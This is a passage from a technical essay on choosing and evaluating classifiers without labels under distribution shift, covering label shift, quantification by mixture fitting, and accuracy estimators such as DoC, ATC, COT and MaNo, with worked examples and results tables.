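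APNIC's *Reliable IoT network traffic inference* (2025), a post on the Asia-Pacific internet registry's blog, shows how this happens in a case study of traffic from four types of device over more than three years. The researchers trained 100 decision trees on data from September 2019 to August 2020 and tested them on 200,000 later flows. The trees' most important feature was the size of the largest packet payload in a flow. For each month, the researchers measured the Hellinger distance between this feature's distribution and its distribution in the training period.

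For device type C1, accuracy fell in November 2022 as the distance grew, and it recovered in October 2023 as the distance shrank. For device type C2, the distance also grew a great deal, but accuracy did not fall.

The trees divide the range of payload sizes into regions and assign each region to a device type. C1's payloads moved into a region assigned to C2, so the trees misclassified C1 as C2. C2's payloads also changed, but they stayed inside C2's region. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the boundary between the two regions lies at 600 bytes. Payloads that grow from 550 to 650 bytes cross it, but payloads that grow from 800 to 1,300 bytes do not, even though they change by five times as much.

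The study measured drift in an input feature, not in scores. Measuring drift in scores might have avoided the false alarm for C2, because the score distribution would have stayed the same if the trees were equally confident throughout C2's region. But that uniform confidence could also have hidden the failure for C1. Once C1's payloads were well inside C2's region, the trees could have classified them as C2 as confidently as they had once classified them as C1.

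Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested scores directly in *When to Trust a PFN*, using models that classify the rows of a table after reading a set of labelled examples. They compared methods that raise an alarm when a batch of 128 unlabelled rows looks unfamiliar, with a threshold that allows false alarms on 5% of ordinary batches. They counted a shift as harmful in the seven of their 14 datasets where accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. Two of the methods use the model's outputs. One uses the highest class probability, which is the score discussed here. The other, BBSD, compares all the class probabilities with those on familiar data. The table shows how often these two methods raised an alarm on some of the datasets.

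| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Alarms, highest probability | Alarms, all probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Reviews | −1.5 | 22% | 25% |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 100% | 98% |
| CivilComments | −7.4 | 100% | 61% |
| UCI Heart Disease | −15.6 | 74% | 81% |
| Covertype | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

Both methods raised an alarm on every batch from Adult Income, where the model had become more accurate, and missed some batches from UCI Heart Disease, where its accuracy had fallen by almost 16 points. Across all 14 datasets, the method using the highest probability raised an alarm for about 95% of the harmful batches and 55% of the harmless ones. The method using all probabilities did so for 88% and 53%. An alarm was therefore more likely when accuracy had fallen, but a change in scores was weak evidence that it had.

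Nguyen and colleagues explain why no such method can be perfect. Let M be the set of inputs that a model gets wrong, and suppose that the shift leaves the correct labels unchanged. The model's error is the share of data that falls in M, so

change in accuracy = old share in M − new share in M

Data can move within M, or within the region outside it, without affecting accuracy, but the score distribution still changes if the data moves to inputs with different scores. Finding M requires labels. The paper's own detector was designed to ignore harmless shifts. It did this better than the other detectors overall, but still raised an alarm on at least 98% of the Bank Marketing batches.

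### How likely are these failures in practice?

A natural reply is that real shifts are seldom adversarial. Nobody chooses a household's labels to defeat a selection rule. Ben-David and colleagues themselves accept that domain adaptation works in practice, but they ask for assumptions that an expert in the application could judge. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) makes a similar objection to a related hardness result, arguing that the result proves only that some adaptation problems are hard and has no bearing on those that would be easy to learn without the shift.

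Random label noise, an ordinary kind of change, can lower accuracy without changing the scores or the order of the candidates. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) considers labels that become wrong at random while the inputs stay the same. If 20% of the labels flip in a two-class problem, a model with an accuracy of 0.90 drops to 0.74 and one with 0.80 drops to 0.68. The scores don't reflect either drop, but the better model is still ahead.

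Changes that affect particular devices are more dangerous. In the twelve-home study, each of the 24 device types appears to count equally towards accuracy, so one type accounts for about 4.2 percentage points. If a firmware update makes one candidate fail on a type that another still recognises, it can wipe out a four-point lead. The distance between the failing candidate's score distributions also stays small if the candidate remains confident. Manufacturers release such updates regularly, so this can happen without an adversary.

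Whether such cases are rare depends on the application, and developers can collect evidence on this if they have labelled data from several environments. They can treat each environment in turn as new, run the rule without its labels, and then use the labels to compare the chosen model's accuracy with that of the best candidate and the pooled model. They should also check how much each model's overconfidence changes between environments. If it changes by about the same amount for all candidates, confident mistakes will rarely affect the choice.

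Such a test becomes more informative mainly by covering more environments, since extra records from the same homes add little. If the rule chose well in all of 20 randomly drawn homes, the provider could be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 14% of homes like them. With 100 homes, the limit would be 3%. In the twelve-home study, a small test of this kind, the rule hardly did better than chance.

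Knowing what causes the changes can also support the rule. For the insect trap, researchers can prepare for the main cause, temperature, but no one can list the firmware updates of the next few years. The trees in the APNIC case study had been in use for more than two years when C1's accuracy fell, so a test that covered only the first two years would have missed the failure.

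## What happens when the mix of classes changes?

Label shift, a change only in the proportions of the classes, moves a model's score distribution even when the model performs as well as before. With some kinds of score, the best models' distributions move the most.

### Why a good model looks far from home

Take a problem with two classes, positive and negative, and let the score be the model's probability for the positive class. Let F₊(x) be the share of positive records with a score of at most x, and F₋(x) the same share for negative records. If positives make up a share p₀ of the reference data and p of the new data, the two cumulative distributions are

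reference: F₀(x) = p₀ · F₊(x) + (1 − p₀) · F₋(x)

new: F(x) = p · F₊(x) + (1 − p) · F₋(x)

Label shift leaves F₊ and F₋ unchanged, so subtracting one line from the other gives

F(x) − F₀(x) = (p − p₀) · (F₊(x) − F₋(x))

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest absolute value of the left-hand side, so

KS = |p − p₀| · K, where K = max |F₊(x) − F₋(x)|

K is the distance between the score distributions of the two classes. It is 0 if positives and negatives get the same scores, and 1 if some threshold separates them perfectly. If positives tend to score higher, K is also the largest tpr + tnr − 1 that any threshold can reach. For a given change in the mix, a model's distance is therefore proportional to K, which measures how well the model separates the classes.

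Suppose models A and B both come from environments where half the records are positive. A gives a high score of 0.95 to 95% of positives and 5% of negatives, and a low score of 0.05 to the rest. B gives a high score of 0.70 to 70% of positives and 30% of negatives, and a low score of 0.30 to the rest. Both are calibrated in their original environments. In the new environment, only 20% of records are positive.

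| Model | Separation K | High scores at home | High scores in the new environment | KS distance | Accuracy in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 50% | 23% | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.4 | 50% | 38% | 0.12 | 0.70 |

The rule selects B, which is 25 points less accurate. It still selects B if we use Wasserstein or Jensen–Shannon instead. The Wasserstein distance is 0.243 for A and 0.048 for B, a wider gap than before, because A's two scores also lie further apart. Jensen–Shannon gives 0.24 for A and 0.10 for B.

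Each candidate has its own p₀, which also affects its distance. A model that separates the classes as well as A does, but comes from a home where 25% of records are positive, would have a distance of 0.045 and beat both existing candidates. The rule therefore partly favours models from homes with a similar mix of classes. Developers can adjust a model to a new mix without retraining it, which weakens the case for this preference.

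Researchers who monitor data streams ran into the same problem. In *On the Need of Class Ratio Insensitive Drift Tests for Data Streams*, Maletzke, dos Reis and colleagues (2018) criticize early label-free drift detectors for repeatedly raising alarms when class proportions change, even though the changes would not harm the classifier.

### Confidence scores and many classes

The twelve-home study weakens the effect by using a different score, the confidence in the predicted class. In the example, A is 95% confident and B is 70% confident, whichever class they predict. Their confidence distributions don't change with the mix of classes, so both have a distance of zero.

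With many classes, let Gₖ be the cumulative distribution of confidence among records that truly belong to class k, and let πₖ and π′ₖ be that class's old and new shares. The gap between the new and reference distributions is then

Σ (π′ₖ − πₖ) · Gₖ(x)

The changes in share add up to zero, so the gap vanishes if the model's scores have the same distribution for every class. The rule penalises models whose confidence differs between classes. Suppose that model C gives scores above 0.9 to 90% of camera records and 40% of plug records, and is right about 95% of cameras and 80% of plugs. Model D has the same score distribution for both devices and is right about 75% of each. If the mix changes from equal numbers of camera and plug records to 80% camera records, C's share of scores above 0.9 rises by 15 percentage points, so its Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is at least 0.15, while D's is zero. The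 rule selects D, even though D's accuracy is still 0.75 and C's has risen from 0.875 to 0.92 because C recognises cameras better than plugs.

This probably affected the twelve-home results, because a few busy devices dominate the histograms and a change in one household's habits could shift them. If each device type counts equally towards accuracy, as the study suggests, pure label shift does not change accuracy, so any distance between histograms caused by a change in the mix is noise.

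### Removing the effect of the mix

The remedy is to store a separate score distribution for each class and let the proportions vary. For two classes it works as follows.

1. Collect each candidate's held-out scores by cross-validation, as before, but keep the scores of positives and negatives apart. Call the two histograms P₊ and P₋.
2. Run the candidate on the new data and make a histogram Q of its scores.
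3. For a trial share α of positives, build the mixture αP₊ + (1 − α)P₋ and measure its distance D from Q.
4. Find the α with the smallest distance. This α is the estimated share of positives in the new data, and the distance that remains is the *misfit*:

misfit = min D(αP₊ + (1 − α)P₋, Q), taken over α from 0 to 1

5. Compare the candidates by their misfit instead of their raw distance.

In the example, the share of high scores in A's mixture is 0.05 + 0.90α. That share is 0.23 in the new data, so α = 0.20. For B, 0.30 + 0.40α = 0.38 also gives α = 0.20. Both candidates recover the true share of positives and have a misfit of zero.

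The correction removes the penalty on A, but misfit can no longer rank the candidates, because under pure label shift each one fits its own mixture apart from sampling noise. They can instead be ranked by putting the estimated share, p, into the earlier formula, accuracy = tpr · p + tnr · (1 − p). With tpr and tnr taken from the labelled home data, this gives 0.95 for A and 0.70 for B. Volpi and colleagues' 2025 method also relies on label shift to choose a model's settings directly for the unlabelled data it will classify.

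Developers can use the same estimate to improve the models before comparing them. When the share of positives falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the odds that a record is positive fall to a quarter of what they were. A score of 0.80 used to mean odds of 4 to 1 and now means even odds, so the threshold for predicting "positive" should rise from 0.50 to 0.80. A's high scores of 0.95 are still above the threshold, but B's scores of 0.70 no longer are. B should now label every record negative, which raises its accuracy from 70% to 80%. The drift test by Maletzke and colleagues similarly estimates the current class ratio and adapts the threshold of a classifier trained on balanced data. They report that this classifier did better than one trained on data with the same imbalance as the current data, so a stored model from a home with a different mix may still be a good candidate.

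### Estimating the proportions

Step 4 estimates how common each class is in an unlabelled sample, a problem called *quantification* that has its own literature. *QuaPy* (Moreo, Esuli and Sebastiani, 2021) presents an open-source Python framework for it. The simplest method, classifying every record and counting the predictions, is biased. In the example, B would count 38% positives when the true share is 20%. B's errors cancel out only when half the records are positive, and the bias grows linearly as the share moves away from half.

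A correction that Lipton, Wang and Smola published in 2018, known as black-box shift estimation, uses the classifier's known error rates. If q is the share of new records that the classifier labels positive, then q = tpr · p + (1 − tnr) · (1 − p), and solving for p gives

p = (q − (1 − tnr)) / (tpr + tnr − 1)

The denominator measures how well the classifier separates the two classes at its threshold. Dividing by it magnifies any noise in q, so a classifier that separates the classes poorly gives a noisier estimate of p. With 100 independent new records and exactly known error rates, the standard error of p is about 0.05 for A and 0.12 for B.

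The method extends to many classes through the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each label to records of each class. For 24 device types, this gives 24 equations for 24 unknown shares. But the matrix has 576 entries, and for a per-environment model they must be estimated from a single home's labelled data. The bathroom scale produced only about 220 records per home in the twelve-home study, so estimates of its error rates would be rough.

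Fitting 24 class proportions to the study's confidence histogram would work even less well, because most of the scores fall into about three bins, and a mixture with 24 adjustable proportions can match almost any three numbers. One could instead count records by predicted class and confidence bin together. With three bins per class, the 24 proportions would have to fit 72 shares, so a poor fit could be detected, but each bin would hold fewer records.

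### Which distance fits mixtures best?

Fitting the mixture also requires a distance measure, and there is a large comparison of the options. *DyS* (Maletzke, dos Reis and colleagues, 2019) builds on HDy, a 2013 method that fits mixtures using the Hellinger distance. HDy repeats the fit with 10, 20 and so on up to 110 bins and takes the median of the 11 estimates. DyS allows any distance and any number of bins.

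The researchers tested it on 24 public two-class datasets. They trained random forests of 200 trees on half of each dataset and drew test samples of 10 to 500 records from the other half. They varied the share of positives from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point, with ten samples at each step.

Most distances gave their best estimates with no more than 20 bins. For the Hellinger distance, 14 bins or fewer were enough in 95% of cases, far below most of the range of bin counts that HDy used. Using many bins worked better with larger samples, because fewer bins were nearly empty.

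When the researchers tuned the number of bins for each distance, the Topsøe distance came first. Topsøe is twice the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance, so minimising either one gives the same mixture. SORD, which the researchers designed to work on raw scores without bins, is the Wasserstein distance applied to a mixture. It came fourth against the tuned distances and first when the binned distances used HDy's original bins. The researchers' version of Kolmogorov–Smirnov came last of 13 after tuning and seventh before.

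Small differences in this ranking mean little. Jensen difference and Topsøe ranked separately, although Jensen difference is exactly half of Topsøe and should give the same estimates from the same histograms. The tuning also used the same datasets as the final comparison, which favoured the measures with bins. Kolmogorov–Smirnov did worse by a larger margin, although it did better than Wasserstein in the twelve-home study. But DyS tested only how well a distance finds the right mixture for one model, and a distance that does this well may not be good at comparing different models.

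### Finding the environment and the mix together

*Classifying and Counting with Recurrent Contexts* (Reis and colleagues, 2018) uses mixture fitting for the problem that the score-distance rule tries to solve. It deals with data that switch between known conditions while the class proportions vary. Each stored condition has its own class distributions. The method fits a mixture for every condition, picks the condition that fits best, and obtains the class proportions from the same fit. The same group's other 2018 method, by dos Reis and colleagues, identifies conditions by comparing score distributions directly.

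An invented example from the insect trap shows why this is useful. The trap stores one forest for cool weather and one for warm weather, each trained on equal numbers of two species. One cool evening, the first species makes up only 20% of the passages. The table gives the percentages of low, middle and high scores.

| Forest | First species | Second species | New scores | Raw KS distance | Misfit (KS) |
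|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 10 / 20 / 70 | 70 / 20 / 10 | 58 / 20 / 22 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Warm | 10 / 40 / 50 | 50 / 40 / 10 | 40 / 20 / 40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The raw distance selects the warm forest because it doesn't distinguish a change in the mix of species from a change in weather. The misfit selects the cool forest because no mix of species from the warm forest would match the new data. In the warm forest, 40% of each species gets middle scores, so any mix of the two would also have 40% middle scores, but the new data have only 20%.

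Maletzke and colleagues, in the DyS paper, describe the 2018 method as a slightly changed version of HDy. One change is that it finds the best α with a *ternary search*, whereas HDy tries values along the whole range from 0 to 1. A ternary search compares the distance at two points, one third and two thirds of the way along the range, discards the outer third next to the point with the larger distance, and repeats on what remains. Twelve rounds narrow α to within 0.01, with 24 distance calculations instead of about 100. If the distance had several dips, the search could settle in the wrong one, but Reis and colleagues found that such dips lie very close to the true minimum and that the ternary search was generally more precise as well as faster.

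The DyS experiments also reuse data from the 2018 paper. Two of the datasets, AedesSex and AedesQuinx, each contain 24,000 examples with 27 features, and a handwriting dataset contains 4,014 examples. For a preprocessed collection of 8,800 spoken Arabic digits, the task is to recognise the speaker's sex. All of these problems have two classes, far fewer than the 24 in a home router's traffic.

Pashamokhtari and colleagues based their rule on this method but left out the mixture, so their poor results don't show how well the original method would have worked in the twelve homes. However, adding the mixture would have been hard with 24 classes.

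### When the correction fails

The mixture assumes that each class keeps its score distribution. Suppose that half of the records in a new environment are still positive, but the positives have become harder to recognise, and A gives a high score to only 55% of them instead of 95%. A's overall share of high scores falls to 30%. The mixture 0.05 + 0.90α fits this share with zero misfit at α ≈ 0.28, so the estimated accuracy is still 0.95, although A's actual accuracy has fallen to 0.75. The raw distance of 0.20 would at least have shown that something had changed, whereas the correction makes the change look like a shortage of positives.

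Finer histograms can reveal such a change if it creates a pattern that no mixture can reproduce, as with the warm forest, but they can't detect concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

Comparing the candidates' estimates is a further check that needs no new data. All candidates score the same records, so under label shift their estimates of the share of positives should agree. If the harder positives affect A but not B, A's estimate is 0.28 and B's is 0.50. This disagreement shows that at least one model's class distributions have changed, but not which model's. If the change affected both models in the same way, their estimates could agree and still be wrong.

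*Binary quantification in non-stationary scenarios* (Maletzke, 2019) notes that most quantification methods assume only the class proportions change. The thesis describes how existing methods perform worse when the quality of the scores also changes, and proposes one that accounts for this. It also finds that which method does best depends on the number of records in a batch, so a provider can't assume that the best method in a comparison will also be best for batches of a different size.

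In *Tolerant Machine Learning for Deficient Training Data*, Denham (2022) tests whether only the class proportions have changed before choosing a method to estimate them. He might be estimating, for example, how common each type of fault is among an appliance manufacturer's warranty claims. He first uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to detect any shift. If there is one, he uses an "Adjusted Kolmogorov-Smirnov" test to check for a shift beyond the class proportions. Denham found that choosing a method with this pair of tests gave the best balance between the quality of the estimates and computing time. For more general shifts, he proposes a method whose prediction intervals were more reliable than those of existing methods. A model-selection rule could use the same sequence and apply the accuracy formula only when the second test finds nothing. But passing that test is weak evidence when another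 kind of change can look like a new mix of classes, as A's harder positives did.

Mixture fitting also fails when a model barely separates the classes. If K is 0.05, a fall in the share of positives from 0.5 to 0.2 moves the score distribution by only 0.015. In a sample of 1,000 independent records, chance can easily move it further, so the fitted share could take almost any value. The correction doesn't exclude the football forecaster either. Its two class distributions are identical, so every α fits equally well and the misfit is zero.

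## Can score distributions predict how accurate one model will be?

Much of the research on evaluation without labels estimates how accurate one finished classifier is on each of many unlabelled datasets. This task is easier than choosing among models. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) calls it "dataset-centric" and calls the comparison of many models on one dataset "model-centric".

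Predicting one model's accuracy is easier than choosing between models because the classifier's tendency to score too high or too low stays the same. Suppose that model A's mean score is always 0.05 above its accuracy, and model B's is always 0.15 above. Each model's mean score then tracks its own accuracy perfectly across datasets. But on a new dataset where A's mean score is 0.80 and B's is 0.85, B looks better, although its accuracy is 0.70 and A's is 0.75.

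Choosing among models can also require more accurate estimates than monitoring one model. An estimate that is five points off can still warn a provider that accuracy has fallen from 90% to 60%. It may be useless for choosing among the per-environment models in the twelve-home study, where the best was only about four points better than one picked at random. An error that affects all candidates equally doesn't affect the choice, however, because it leaves their order unchanged.

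### The change in mean confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy, *average confidence*, is the mean score on the new data. For neural networks on unfamiliar data, it is usually too high. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed a correction called *difference of confidences* (DoC):

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy and mean score on held-out data from home.
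2. Measure its mean score on the new data.
3. Add the change in the mean score to the home accuracy.

estimated accuracy = home accuracy + (new mean score − home mean score)

For example, a classifier might have an accuracy of 0.80 at home, where it gives 80% of its predictions a score of 0.95 and the rest 0.60, so its mean score is 0.88. In the new environment, only 60% of its predictions score 0.95 and the other 40% score 0.60, so its mean score falls to 0.81. Average confidence estimates the new accuracy as 0.81, which is higher than at home. DoC subtracts the 0.07 drop in mean score from the home accuracy and estimates 0.73.

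DoC assumes that b, the classifier's overconfidence, is still 0.08 in the new environment. If b grows as the data become less like the original data, the estimate is too high. Guillory and colleagues therefore use several labelled, shifted datasets to fit a straight line that predicts the change in accuracy from the change in mean score. If accuracy fell by 1.5 points for every point the mean score fell on those datasets, the estimate in the example would be 0.80 − 1.5 × 0.07 ≈ 0.70.

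The researchers tested this on 12 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fitted the lines on photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur, then estimated accuracy on other corruptions and on six naturally different datasets, including sketches and video frames. They did the same with measures of the distance between datasets, two of which are common in domain adaptation. Both compare features from a network's second-to-last layer. The *Fréchet distance* measures how far apart the datasets are in the mean and covariance of their features. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is based on the smooth function of the features whose average differs most between the datasets. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points.

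| Method | New corruptions | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy has not changed | 33 | 23 |
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| MMD with regression | below 7.6 | 10 |
| Fréchet distance with regression | 3.9 | above 9.2 |
| DoC with regression | 3.9 | 5.0 |

On natural shifts, DoC's error in predicting accuracy was about 46% lower than average confidence's. Without the regression, DoC's error was 7.2 points, which was lower than the error of any feature distance. The Fréchet distance did as well as DoC on corruptions, but the line fitted to corruptions did not predict accuracy well on natural shifts. Accuracy seems to fall by different amounts for the same feature distance, depending on what caused that distance.

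DoC's sign shows whether confidence rose or fell, which a distance cannot show, but the experiment doesn't establish that this explains DoC's success. Accuracy mostly moved in one direction, with the classifiers losing an average of 23 points on natural shifts and 33 on corruptions. DoC also uses scores, unlike the feature distances, and that alone could explain the result.

DoC gave worse estimates than average confidence for two kinds of blur. It also brought no improvement for one of the 12 classifiers, whose training had included artificially altered images. Because that training had prepared it for corruptions, a line fitted on corrupted images was a poor guide to its behaviour on other images. This case matters when choosing among models, because an error in the estimate for one model can change the ranking.

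The worst results came from ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that its makers picked to fool classifiers. Accuracy fell by 87 points on average. The estimates from DoC were off by 39 points and those from average confidence by 48. Fitting the lines on natural shifts instead of corruptions reduced DoC's error to 29 points.

An internet provider with labels from five homes could fit such lines, since it can test the model trained on each home in the other four. But four points give only a rough line, and a line fitted for one model may not suit another. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) aims for a single function that estimates a model's accuracy from the differences between its behaviour on its training data and on new data, even for models not used to fit the function. The function should also give an interval for each estimate, which would help show whether two candidates are too close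 to separate.

### A threshold instead of an average

Garg and colleagues, whose impossibility theorem rules out any method that works for every shift, proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC) in the same 2022 paper:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on held-out data from home.
2. Find the threshold t for which the share of held-out scores below t equals that error rate.
3. On the new data, take the share of scores below t as the estimated error rate.

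The classifier in the example has an error rate of 20% at home, and 20% of its home scores are 0.60, so any threshold between 0.60 and 0.95 works. In the new environment, 40% of its scores are below the threshold, so ATC estimates its accuracy at 60%. The share of scores below the threshold has to match the share of predictions that are wrong, but the predictions below the threshold don't have to be the wrong ones.

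The same pair of histograms has now given estimates of 0.81, 0.73 and 0.60. Which is closest depends on how often the classifier is right at each score in the new data. Suppose it was right at home in 90% of the cases scored 0.95 and 40% of those scored 0.60. If these rates carried over, the new accuracy would be 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.70. Reweighting the home results to match the new scores gives this figure directly. But if the rates fell to 82% and 27%, the new accuracy would be 0.60, which is the ATC estimate.

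ATC in effect counts every prediction above the threshold as right and the rest as wrong, which exaggerates the effect of a change in the scores. On real shifts, classifiers often also become less accurate at a given score. The exaggeration can make up for that loss, which is probably part of why ATC did so much better than reweighting.

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on image and text datasets. They also included *disagreement*, which trains the same network twice and estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which the two copies disagree. The table shows some of the average errors, in percentage points, after they rescaled the scores to fit the home data.

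| Dataset | Reweighting | DoC | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, corruptions | 10.1 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.5 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images), corruptions | 10.2 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Nonliving-26, unfamiliar kinds of object | 31.5 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 20.1 |

The paper's summary says that ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. That is a fair description of the ImageNet results, but the gain was smaller on Amazon reviews and on unfamiliar kinds of object.

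In the last row, the classes stay the same but their members are new, as when a classifier trained to recognize dogs from golden retrievers is tested on huskies. An average error of 20 points is too large for most purposes. Households have the same problem when a familiar type of device comes from an unfamiliar manufacturer. Regression did not solve this problem. On a similar dataset of living things, fitting a line on familiar kinds reduced DoC's error on unfamiliar kinds from 24.4 points to 13.3, while ATC's error was 10.2 points without any fitting.

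Garg and colleagues also describe an artificial problem in which ATC estimates accuracy exactly. A linear classifier uses one reliable clue and one misleading clue that usually agrees with the label. Its errors and lowest scores occur only where the two clues conflict. If conflicts become more common, errors and low scores increase in proportion, so the old threshold still works. But if the reliable clue also becomes weaker in the new data, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

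### Matching predictions to labels

DoC and ATC, when they use confidence as the score, ignore which class the classifier predicts. Like the score-distance rule, they would miss the model that suddenly labelled most of a home's records as a printer's. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, use the whole vector of class probabilities. Their method, *confidence optimal transport* (COT), works as follows:

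1. Record the classifier's probability vector for each new input.
2. Draw the same number of labels from the training data, which fixes how many there are of each class.
3. Assign one label to each vector. The cost of an assignment is 1 minus the probability that the vector gives to the assigned class.
4. Find the assignment with the lowest total cost. The average cost per record is the estimated error rate.

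Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of camera and plug records. In a new home, the classifier predicts "camera" for eight records out of ten and "plug" for two, each time with a probability of 0.9. Average confidence gives an estimated error of 0.10. COT assigns five labels of each class, to match the training set, so three of the records predicted as cameras must be given a plug label. Each of those three adds 0.9 to the total error, and each of the other seven adds 0.1. The estimated error is (3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.34.

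If half of the new records come from plugs, at least three of the ten predictions must be wrong, so an error of 0.10 is impossible and 0.34 is reasonable. Average confidence amounts to the same calculation with no constraint on the labels, so every record takes the label the classifier predicted, which gives the lowest error estimate. Lu and colleagues use this to explain why average confidence often overestimates accuracy.

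COT depends on the mix of classes staying the same, a limitation the researchers state. If eight of the ten records really came from cameras, for example because the household had started using its camera more, the low estimate of the error could have been correct, and COT would have raised a false alarm.

A variant called COTT adds a threshold, as ATC does. It sets the threshold so that the share of held-out assignments with a higher cost equals the known error rate, then counts the assignments above that threshold in the new data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, COTT's average error was 1.7 points, compared with 3.4 for the better version of ATC and 8.5 for DoC. On the unfamiliar objects of Nonliving-26, the errors were 10.5 points for COTT, 16.6 for ATC and 30.5 for DoC. But on a collection of online comments whose mix of classes had changed, COTT was off by 4.7 points and DoC by 1.0.

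Garg and colleagues had found an error of 11 points for DoC on that collection of comments, using the same type of language model. Differences this large make it risky to compare numbers from different papers.

In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to detectors that must pick out targets from echoes off the surroundings. They want to retrain a detector only when its performance has fallen, because unnecessary updates cost money and can add errors. On measured radar data, their estimates were consistently better than those of other label-free methods. Like COT, the method uses the mix of labels in the training data as its reference, but the share of echoes that come from targets could easily differ in operation.

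### Errors that grow in the softmax

A neural network first gives each class a raw number, its *logit*, and then turns the logits into probabilities. The usual conversion, the *softmax*, raises e to the power of each logit q and divides by the total. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, argue that this step makes errors worse when a network is poorly calibrated. They write the exponential as a sum:

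e^q = 1 + q + q²/2 + q³/6 + …

Any error in q enters every term after the first, and the higher powers magnify it. If two classes have true logits of 2 and 0, the softmax gives odds of e² to 1, or about 7 to 1, in favour of the first. If the network wrongly adds 3 to the first logit, the odds become about 148 to 1.

Their method, MaNo, can stop the sum after q²/2. The odds in the example are then 5 to 1 without the error and 18.5 to 1 with it. The error still matters, but it multiplies the odds by less than 4 instead of by 20. The drawback is that stopping early also shrinks differences between logits that are real. MaNo therefore checks how far the predictions on the whole dataset are from giving every class the same probability. If they are close to equal, which the researchers take as a sign of poor calibration, it uses the short sum. Otherwise it uses the ordinary softmax. The final signal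 is

MaNo = (average of p⁴ over all records and classes)^(1/4)

where p stands for the resulting probabilities. The fourth power gives the most weight to confident predictions. The result is not itself an accuracy, so anyone who wants one has to fit a line on labelled datasets, as with the regression version of DoC.

Xie and colleagues measured each signal by its R², the share of the variation in accuracy between datasets that a straight line accounts for, and averaged the results over three networks. PACS and DomainNet test a classifier on a style of picture it wasn't trained on, such as sketches instead of photographs.

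| Signal | CIFAR-10, corruptions | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| ATC | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| COT | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| MaNo | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Almost any signal predicts accuracy on corruptions, where the same damage comes in graded strengths. The methods differ more on changes of style, where the Fréchet distance does better than average confidence, though only barely on DomainNet. This seems to contradict Guillory and colleagues, but they used a stricter test. R² only measures how well a line fits the datasets at hand, while they tested whether a line fitted on one kind of shift could predict accuracy on another.

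The evidence that the softmax is the cause is mixed. With one network on PACS, the short sum raised MaNo's R² from 0.54 to 0.83, but on another dataset, Office-Home, it made no difference. It also barely changed the R² of average confidence on PACS, which went from 0.59 to 0.57.

### How the methods compare now

Deng and colleagues compared 12 signals on four groups of image datasets. Averaged over the groups, R² was about 0.87 for average confidence and DoC, 0.88 for ATC and MaNo, and 0.97 for COT. The nuclear norm, which also uses the whole table of predicted probabilities, did slightly better than COT. The 12 signals did not include the Fréchet distance or MMD.

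For a single classifier, DoC is just average confidence plus a constant, and adding a constant cannot change how well a line fits. A comparison by R² therefore gives DoC no credit for its main advantage, which is to correct the level of the estimate. (The small differences between the two in the published results probably come from rescaling the values before fitting.)

The reliability of the confidence signals also depended heavily on the network. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, ATC had an R² of 0.98 for DenseNet but 0.41 for ConvNeXt, while COT stayed above 0.95 for both. COT became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one, but average confidence and DoC did not. The imbalance was much greater in the twelve homes, where the speaker produced around 750 times as many records as the bathroom scale.

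Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tested accuracy estimates on 197 shifts, using classifiers trained mostly on unequal class sizes. DoC was off by 10.4 points on average and ATC by 4.4. Giving each predicted class its own threshold reduced ATC's error to 3.5 points, and rescaling the scores class by class beforehand reduced it to 2.9. Class-specific settings suit a classifier that is reliable about cameras but unreliable about plugs, because a surplus of camera predictions no longer distorts the estimate for plugs. Errors remained large in extreme cases, such as when the test data contained only the two rarest classes. There the methods were off by 27 points on average, and by 22 with separate settings for each class.

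Their results for *sensitivity*, the share of each class that a classifier recognises, are more relevant to the twelve homes, because accuracy there appears to be an average over device types. Estimates for individual classes were off by 20 points on average, and by 15 with the class-specific versions. Some of these errors would cancel in an average over 24 types, but overall accuracy is easier to estimate.

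Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, object to relying on a classifier's own outputs, because the shift that causes the errors also distorts the scores. They combine the classifier's predictions with those of a second, general-purpose model and measure how well the classifier agrees with the combination. With CLIP, which matches images to text, as the general model, their estimates were off by an average of 6.5 points over 10 benchmarks. COTT, then three years old, came second with 6.7. With a different general model the new method's error was 7.3, so its lead over COTT depends on which general model is used. A provider would also need a general model that works on flow records.

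### What an unsigned distance throws away

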